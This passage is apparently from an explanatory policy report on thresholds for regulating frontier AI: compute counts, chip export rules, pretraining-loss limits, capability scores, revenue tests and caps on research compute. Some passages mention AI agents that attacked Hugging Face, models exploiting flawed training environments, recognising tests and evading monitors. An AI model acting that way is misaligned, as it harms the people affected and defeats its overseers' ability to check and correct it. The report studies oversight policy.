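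California also treats companies that adapt someone else's model differently than the EU does. A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. A company that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model with less compute than that is not a frontier developer, even though the combined total is above 10²⁶ operations.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model if their training compute cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer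 to California's law, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### What happened when export rules counted bandwidth

Under US export controls, developers replaced the input that a rule counted. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales of certain chips to China. The rule covered a chip if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and if its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was at least 4,800.

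Nvidia's A100 passed both tests. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 312 × 16 is 4,992. Within weeks, Nvidia was selling a version for China, the A800, that was just as fast at arithmetic but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. It later made a similar version of its stronger H100, called the H800. The rule applied only to chips that passed both tests, so lowering the bandwidth was enough to exempt the modified chips.

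Slower connections harmed training less than regulators assumed. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, using software that kept the chips calculating while data moved between them.

In October 2023, the Commerce Department dropped the bandwidth test and relied on processing performance, still weighted by bit length. The weighting prevents a chip's score from depending on which precision its maker quotes. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones scores 16,000 either way. If a chip's scores differ by precision, the highest one counts. The department also added a test of performance relative to the chip's area, since a buyer could otherwise replace one large chip with several small ones.

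Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored just under the new limit but could read its memory faster than the H100 could. This made it well suited to inference, where a chip often spends more time fetching parameters than multiplying them. The government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025. In January 2026 it started to consider exports of stronger chips case by case, with limits on both processing performance and memory bandwidth. Each revision added or changed a measure because the previous rules had left out an input that mattered for some use.

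Weighting by bit length would have a different effect on a limit on total training operations, because developers could do more useful training by using lower precision. Under a weighted limit of 10²⁶ 16-bit operations, a developer could perform 4 × 10²⁶ 4-bit operations. By Frantar and colleagues' measurements, these would be worth about 3 × 10²⁶ 16-bit operations. The EU and California count operations without weighting, so developers there can't make this gain. Unweighted counts are stricter on low-precision training, where the same chips reach the limit sooner.

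### How many models a fixed threshold covers

A fixed threshold covers more models each year as training runs grow and chips get cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many. Kumar and Manning projected that total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that 30 to 40 percent would go to training models for release. They then divided that training compute among runs of different sizes in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023.

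| Models covered | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ operations | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| More than 10²⁶ operations | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Another threshold moves with the frontier and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The median forecast for the number of new models it covers stays at 14 to 16 a year.

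The laws may cover more or fewer models than these forecasts count. Some models will never go on sale in Europe or the United States, and the AI Act may not apply to ones that make only images or video. But the database that Kumar and Manning used leaves out many less prominent models, and the rules may also apply to modified versions. The forecast for 10²⁶ operations now looks uncertain too, because Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer. If other developers have also improved their methods instead of enlarging their training runs, fewer models will cross that threshold than forecast.

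A threshold that rises with the largest training runs keeps the number of covered models manageable, but over time more capable models fall below it. Suppose the largest runs grow fourfold and methods become ten times as efficient each year. A threshold that starts at 10²⁶ operations and follows the largest runs would reach 1.6 × 10²⁷ after two years. To keep covering models with the same capability, it would have to fall to 10²⁴, or to 2.5 × 10²⁵ if efficiency only doubled each year.

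Whether to raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on its purpose. Transformer would use it to find new dangers when they first appear, probably in the largest models, and would raise it if tests of those models found nothing dangerous. A regulator who wants to control a known danger wherever it appears has to lower the threshold as methods improve, which brings more small developers under it. Hyperdimensional objects that a rising threshold covers only large companies that already test their models, while smaller companies soon reach the same capability with less compute, and that a fixed threshold eventually covers much of the industry. Heim and Koessler recognise this dilemma, and add that better defences or evidence that a class of models is harmless could justify a higher threshold.

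Transformer replies that the alternatives would be worse for small companies. Without a cheap way to decide which models to test, a government would have to require expensive safety tests for thousands of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. This is the best remaining argument for counting compute. It doesn't depend on an exact relationship between compute and capability, but it does require that few dangerous models fall below the threshold.

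### The dispute over 10²⁵ and 10²⁶

*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California officials said the hack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting incidents, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said the governor should have signed his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it.

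The incident is weak evidence about where to set a compute threshold. SB 53's reporting rule depends largely on whether an incident caused death or injury or greatly increased the risk of catastrophe. A lower threshold would bring more models under the law without changing which incidents developers have to report. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which the company had originally opposed.

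One of California's two reviews of the law is *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report the state published on November 18 with advice from four outside experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the report's main recommendations. They include safety standards set by the state, independent testing throughout development, and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and to limit the use of AI to develop more powerful AI. The baseline standards would apply to all AI companies, so these at least would not depend on a compute threshold.

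The other review deals directly with the threshold. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology has to recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model, though it can't make the change itself. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general adjust which developers the law covers, but legislators replaced that power with the annual recommendation.

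In late November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal safety legislation, and the company proposed a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on November 30 that this was about 100 times below the 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He argued that the rules would therefore reach smaller and independent developers, while companies like Anthropic could absorb the cost more easily.

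Sacks is right that many more developers can afford 10²⁵ operations than 10²⁶. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for such runs would cost about $7 million and $70 million, assuming a fairly low price for chips. They cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations would now cost a little over $3 million, not including staff or earlier experiments. The burden on a company of that size would depend on what the threshold required it to do. A short report would cost little, but a full set of safety tests might cost a large share of what the company spent on training.

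His comparison with leading models is less convincing. Some of the 2026 Claude models that advanced the frontier took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so they exceed the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten. A threshold of 10²⁶ would miss them, unless the legal count included computation that Anthropic left out of its figure. The disclosure therefore supports a threshold below 10²⁶ if the aim is to cover the most capable models, but it also shows that the number of operations is a poor guide to which models those are.

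A revenue test could exempt small developers from a low threshold, as SB 53 already does for its most demanding duties. Replacing the count of training operations entirely would be harder, because California requires its Department of Technology to consider five factors, including whether developers can tell in advance that a rule will apply to them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. These resemble the advantages that Heim and Koessler claim for training compute, whereas a developer can't know a model's loss or capability score before training it.

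## Measuring results, or the developer, instead of inputs

A threshold on training operations becomes less accurate as methods improve. Regulators could instead measure the result of training, using pretraining loss or a capability score. They could also measure the company by its revenue, its research spending or the share of its chips it uses for research.

### Pachocki's common limits

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki proposed perplexity as a measure that AI developers could compare and build into shared safety standards. Perplexity rises and falls with loss, so limiting one also limits the other. He published OpenAI's losses as a first step, although competitors can use them to see how far OpenAI's pretraining has come.

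David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, quotes the central passage of Pachocki's proposal. Pachocki expects major new capabilities in models with losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. Before anyone uses such models, he wants developers to agree on how to test them and how to look for holes in the argument that they are safe. He also proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, and further limits would follow. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects chain-of-thought monitoring to keep getting less reliable, and models to get better at recognising tests.

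The proposal doesn't yet set a limit or specify who would judge whether a developer had crossed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, connected it to the White House Accords, under which AI companies agreed to establish safety standards. He hopes the whole field will agree to common limits, according to Mowshowitz.

### What a loss limit absorbs

Loss reflects the combined effect of model size, training text, precision and pretraining methods. A developer who cuts one of these and makes up for it with another reaches the same loss, and so gets no further from a limit on loss. For example, a model a fifth of the compute-optimal size may reach the same loss as the compute-optimal model with 14 times the training compute. A compute limit could allow the larger model and forbid the smaller one, while a loss limit would treat them alike. A loss limit would also cover any improvement in loss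 from repeated text, synthetic text or a teacher model, without anyone having to decide which operations to count.

Better pretraining methods don't weaken a loss limit either. If a new method reaches a loss of 0.70 with a tenth of the operations, a compute limit has to fall tenfold to keep covering the same models, but a loss limit of 0.70 can stay the same. Mowshowitz reports that Tenobrus, who works at METR but was speaking personally, preferred perplexity to compute for this reason. Much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

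Developers can also know a model's loss earlier than most other results. They can forecast it from small runs and measure it throughout pretraining, so they could plan a run to end with its loss above the limit, or stop a run whose loss was about to fall below it.

But the measurement would have to be precise. Under the 2020 power law, lowering the loss from 0.76, the lowest in OpenAI's series, to 0.70 would take about five times as much compute if methods stayed the same. Lowering it from 0.70 to 0.68 would multiply the compute by a further 1.8, so a limit at one end of Pachocki's range would be much stricter than one at the other.

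Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal ability. A limit based on loss would treat two mixture-of-experts models with equal loss the same way, even though the one that uses more computation per token may reason better.

### Comparing losses between companies

Manheim points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers the average error per token, or loss. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total error of 750. If the first splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the second into 1,250, their losses are 0.75 and 0.60. A rule that covered models with a loss below 0.70 would cover only the second.

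A simple solution to this problem is to divide the total error by the number of characters or bytes in the file. Three OpenAI employees responded to the criticism by saying that such an adjustment was not hard and that the company had not made a specific proposal. Manheim accepts that the wording leaves room for an adjustment, but thinks a company acting in good faith shouldn't leave it to others to explain why its rule would be unfair.

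The choice of test text is harder to correct for, since OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, which favours models trained mostly on code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, think an independent party could fairly easily build a shared test set for all the leading companies (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). That party would have to keep the text secret, since a model trained on it would get an artificially low loss.

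As an easier first step, Mowshowitz suggests that each company publish its losses on its own scale. Outsiders could then track the change from one model to the next and see whether the company was speeding up, but a numerical limit shared by all companies would still need a common scale.

### When loss and ability come apart

A model's loss can also rise without the model becoming less useful. Loss depends on how much probability the model gives to the right token, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh many correct predictions. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the more accurate of two models doesn't always have the lower perplexity. A more confident model has lower perplexity only if its accuracy has also risen enough.

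For example, suppose two models make a series of choices between two options. The first gives its preferred option a probability of 80 percent and is right 80 percent of the time, so its average loss is 0.50. The second gives its preferred option a probability of 99 percent and is right 85 percent of the time. It is more accurate, but its average loss is 0.70 because each mistake has a loss of 4.6. It would have to be right more than 89 percent of the time to have the lower loss.

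In ordinary research this is a minor problem, since developers train their models to lower the loss. Under a limit, they would have a reason to want a higher loss. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan argues that some changes in training could raise the measured loss without making the model weaker, with almost no downside for the developer. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that never used the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on normal text, because it would give zero probability to tokens that do occur.

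Anyone would notice that case, but others would be ambiguous. A developer might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in hidden ones. The model's loss on predicting the next token would then be a less natural measure of what it had learned. Larsen and colleagues would therefore want technical auditors to read the training code and the data. The auditors could also train the model further to bring out abilities that its loss didn't reflect. If a small amount of training lowered the loss sharply, the original figure had probably understated the model's abilities.

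Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, considers perplexity very easy to distort. Manheim replies that most other plausible measures are easier to distort, though he agrees that a developer could deliberately spoil the result on a particular test set. Larsen and colleagues expect people to notice the worst cases and improve the standard over time. An outsider would therefore need access to the developer's code and data, not just the finished model, to check a loss limit properly.

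### Capability gains outside pretraining

In his reply to Pachocki, published on December 4, 2026, Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool. One of the three drawbacks he sees in using it as a limit is that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. It doesn't reflect inference compute either. In a passage Faisal quotes, Kaplan writes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A model with a very low loss is almost certainly capable, but a model with a higher loss may be just as capable after reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would therefore cover few weak models but could miss strong ones. A limit of 0.89, for example, would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

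Kaplan also worries that if a limit kept developers from improving pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. In reinforcement learning, a model practises in an environment, a set of tasks with a way of scoring the results. If the scoring is flawed, training can reward the model for exploiting the flaw. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of these environments and evidence that defective ones contributed to some recent incidents.

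Pachocki had listed advances outside pretraining among the challenges for his proposal, along with comparison between companies, the difference between loss and results on practical tests, and the unknown minimum loss. The phrase "and other measurements" leaves room for a second limit. Larsen and colleagues argue that missing advances outside pretraining makes a loss limit incomplete but not harmful, and that companies could add limits on later training once they had a working standard. But they also think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. Such a system could probably help build still more capable AI despite the limit.

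Whether that is right depends on how much reinforcement learning can improve a model from a fixed starting point. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the model with the better starting point had a higher ceiling. If that holds for the largest models, a loss limit would eventually constrain the gains from reinforcement learning too. But the ceiling also depends on the training method, so the experiments give no estimate of how much capability developers could still add to a model with a loss of 0.70.

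### Choosing where to set the limit

Nobody knows which capabilities appear at which loss. Mowshowitz reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on it. Pachocki says he doesn't know what new capabilities to expect at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and that existing tests may not cover them. A regulator worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons could not tell from the curve which loss is safe.

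The scale is harder to interpret because the lowest possible loss is unknown. If it were 0.60 on OpenAI's test code, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38 percent of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, that drop would remove 13 percent. The same limit could therefore be near the end of what pretraining can achieve or still near the middle.

Larsen and colleagues think these uncertainties affect mainly when to start slowing down. They believe that AI companies should already be slowing down, because safety methods and security are inadequate, so they don't need to know exactly what the next capability will be. That reply works for a temporary pause at the current level, but not for a series of limits, because someone has to decide how far apart to place them.

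Pachocki's milestones are a partial answer, because they tie each limit to progress in monitoring. Stein-Perlman objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that going further would be safe, and doubts that anyone will find a way soon. Developers might then have no agreed way to lift a limit, or might lift it after reaching a milestone that didn't make the next models safe.

### Unused progress behind a limit

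Under a loss limit, developers can keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them in a full-sized run. Larsen and colleagues call the resulting stock of unused progress an overhang. If developers later lifted or broke the limit, they could catch up very quickly. Others could also steal the methods and use them at once.

A rough calculation shows how large the jump might be. Suppose a limit of 0.70 lasts for a year in which methods become six times as efficient, as Ho and colleagues estimate. A company that then used its old amount of compute with the new methods would get the equivalent of six times the compute. By the 2020 power law, a single run would lower its loss to about 0.64, well below Pachocki's range. Any extra chips it had bought in the meantime would lower the loss further.

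Kaplan also warns that companies would use the waiting time to find better training methods, according to Lorica. Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the later burst of progress does more damage than the delay prevents. Developers might avoid the burst by raising the allowed capability gradually. Still, Larsen and colleagues would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining methods.

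Most ways of slowing AI create an overhang of unused resources or progress. If companies must use fewer chips for research, they can switch those chips back later. If they must wait before using a new model, they accumulate capable models that they haven't used. Larsen and colleagues think Pachocki's proposal would build up somewhat less unused progress than a limit on general capability, because it allows later training to continue. Kaplan criticises the proposal for leaving that training unrestricted. A stricter limit would reduce the problem Kaplan describes but increase the overhang.

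### The measures Kaplan prefers

Kaplan supports sharing loss data but says a complete system would need to make up for its drawbacks. His main concern is AI that improves itself without human oversight. Besides loss, he proposes tracking three things, which Faisal describes: a capability score for the fully trained model, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index; tests of whether the model can evade the systems that monitor it; and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors working inside the companies would check the figures for models that outsiders can't use.

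The capability score would cover reinforcement learning. The other two measures concern risks that neither loss nor a general score captures well. Two models with the same score could differ widely in their ability to hide what they were doing, and a company could greatly speed up its research by using a model it never released.

Kaplan would combine these measures with Amodei's proposal that companies wait a set time after training a new frontier model before using it to develop stronger AI. Auditors could use that time to run tests that are impossible during pretraining.

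Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes three figures that the company is starting to publish: the share of its AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. It hasn't set limits based on these figures. Doing so would be hard, because there is no agreed way to measure the share of research that AI performs when people and AI agents work on the same project.

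### A capability score as the threshold

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts the results of many tests on one scale, using the type of formula that Ho and colleagues used. The predicted scores depend only on the gap between each model's capability and each test's difficulty, multiplied by the test's slope. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty changes none of the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. Adding tests or models and refitting the formula can also change the scores of models that have not changed, so a law that set a threshold of, say, 150 would have to specify a version of the index.

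A capability score accounts for more of the trade-offs between inputs than any other measure considered so far. It reflects model size, training text, precision, distillation, reinforcement learning and better methods, as far as they affect the tests. But it also depends on how much inference compute the tester allows. On an invented test with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 5 on Ho and colleagues' scale, a model that gets 50 percent has a capability of 2.0. If longer reasoning raises the same model's result to 73 percent, its estimated capability rises to 2.2. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, that increase is equivalent to using 3.3 times the training compute.

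A rule would therefore have to set a token budget. A small budget makes testing cheap but understates what the model can do for a determined user, and AISI found that it understates newer models the most. In 2026, OpenAI's losses began to fall much faster, but neither Epoch's index nor MCI, an index that METR uses, shows the same break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's suggestion that differences in how well models use extra output tokens may partly explain this. Whatever the cause, a regulator who followed loss rather than the indices would have seen a sudden acceleration in 2026.

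A model's score also depends on the effort put into testing. Better tools and instructions can raise the score, but a developer close to a threshold has little reason to look for them. A rule could reduce this problem by having independent testers try to get the highest score they can, but that would make testing slower and more expensive. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

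Scores also become less precise as models approach full marks. Suppose the invented test has 100 questions. Going from 50 to 51 right answers raises the estimated capability by 0.008, equivalent to about 5 percent more training compute. Going from 98 to 99 raises it by 0.14, equivalent to 2.3 times the compute, so one lucky answer could put a model over a threshold. An index with many tests averages out some of this noise, but only if enough of them are still difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are getting harder to measure.

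The greatest practical drawback is that a developer can't measure the final capability score until training ends. By then, the company already has the model and someone may have stolen it. A capability threshold is therefore better suited to decisions about releasing a model, or using it inside the company, than to precautions during training. Testing copies saved earlier in training could give some warning, but a late round of reinforcement learning might add many points to the score.

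A general score can also miss a dangerous speciality. A model trained mainly for biology could have an average overall score but be better than any general model at the one task that worries a regulator. Separate tests for cyberattacks, biology and AI research would detect such models better, though each test would need its own threshold and enough difficult problems.

### Revenue and research spending

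A rule can depend on a fact about the developer, such as its revenue, instead of a measurement of the model. California's SB 53 uses a revenue test for its most demanding duties, which apply only to frontier developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, is above $500 million. Companies know their revenue, accountants already check it, and it doesn't change when a developer trains a smaller model on more text or replaces pretraining with reinforcement learning. It also stays the same under any other trade between technical inputs, including the use of better algorithms or more inference compute.

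It does so only because it measures revenue, which shows that a company has customers and is loosely related to how capable its best model is. A new company with billions of dollars from investors could train a frontier model before selling anything, and so could a government laboratory or a company that keeps its strongest models for its own use. A large retailer could have the revenue without training any models.

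SB 53 excludes the retailer by requiring both high revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But a wealthy developer whose models all stayed below 10²⁶ operations would also have none of these duties, however capable the models were. If either test were enough, the rule would cover that developer, but also the retailer.

Spending on AI research is a closer match, since it would include the new company with no sales. It also covers experiments and failed runs, which a count of one model's training operations leaves out. But using it means deciding what counts as AI research, how to spread the price of chips over several years, and how to treat work by a parent company or supplier. A company that builds its own chips may also spend much less than one that rents them at market prices.

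A fixed spending threshold would lose accuracy faster than a fixed compute threshold, because computation is getting cheaper while training methods also improve. If efficiency rises sixfold a year and the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the cost of training a model of a given capability falls about eightfold a year. Training that costs $1 billion now would cost about $120 million a year later. A developer that distills a rival's model by training on its outputs might spend even less. A spending threshold is therefore better at identifying the companies at the frontier than at identifying everyone who can build a model of a given capability.

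### Limiting the share of compute used for research

Another proposal would limit the activity that makes models more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have AI companies restrict the share of their computing that goes to improving capabilities and use the rest for customers, safety work and other purposes. Their example of a company before any such limit is:

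| Use of compute | What it includes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | Training stronger models, testing new methods, preparing data | 64 percent |
| Serving customers | Answers through apps and programming interfaces | 19 percent |
| Customer use that feeds training | Answers that the company later trains on | 2 percent |
| Safeguards | Monitors that look for misuse | 4 percent |
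| Other research and development | Work with little effect on capabilities | 4 percent |
| Idle | Spare chips, downtime, new equipment | 7 percent |

Capabilities work takes up 66 percent, including the customer use that feeds training. In the example with a limit, its share falls to 20 percent, and the share for serving customers rises to 51 percent.

To produce these figures, the company would record each job's chip type, the time used and the person or program that started it. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. People and AI systems would then sort the jobs into categories. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as unrelated to capabilities. An outside auditor would check the report.

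This limit covers substitutions that a count of one model's training operations can miss. Pretraining, reinforcement learning, generating synthetic text, training a teacher model, running failed experiments and running AI agents that do research inside the company all count toward it. It also slows the search for better methods, which reduces the overhang that Larsen and colleagues worry about with a loss limit. For such reasons, Stein-Perlman prefers it to any limit on the models themselves.

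The main difficulty is deciding what counts as capabilities work. A better method of finding errors in a model's reasoning might make the model both safer and more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that counting everything a company does would leave no room for argument. They prefer a narrower definition, so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety and the public can keep using the models. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than leave out work that speeds up AI. They treat activities that need little compute as negligible. That is reasonable if researchers need large experiments to tell whether new methods work, but the limit would not cover an important idea that they could test with little compute.

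Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure could withstand a company determined to mislead. They are particularly concerned about research on computers outside the company's records and capabilities work labeled as something else. They estimate that auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent with further checks. If that means 6 percent of all the company's compute, a company that reported 20 percent could be using 26 percent, nearly a third more than it reported.

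A limit measured in chip-hours also leaves room for some technical substitutions. A company that moves from 16-bit to 4-bit training gets more useful work from each hour. Better algorithms still achieve more with each operation, though the company would find them more slowly under the limit. Distilling a rival's model takes advantage of the rival's compute, which doesn't appear in the company's own accounts. The limit also doesn't restrict how long customers let a finished model reason.

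Because the limit applies to a share of compute, the amount used for research can also keep growing. Cutting the share from 66 to 20 percent reduces research compute by a factor of 3.3. If the company's total compute grew 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for total computing capacity, its research compute would return to the original amount after about 15 months. To hold research compute constant after the initial cut, the share would have to fall below 8 percent after one year and below 3 percent after two. Lifting the limit would also let the company move its chips back to research at once, a compute overhang that Larsen and colleagues acknowledge in this approach.
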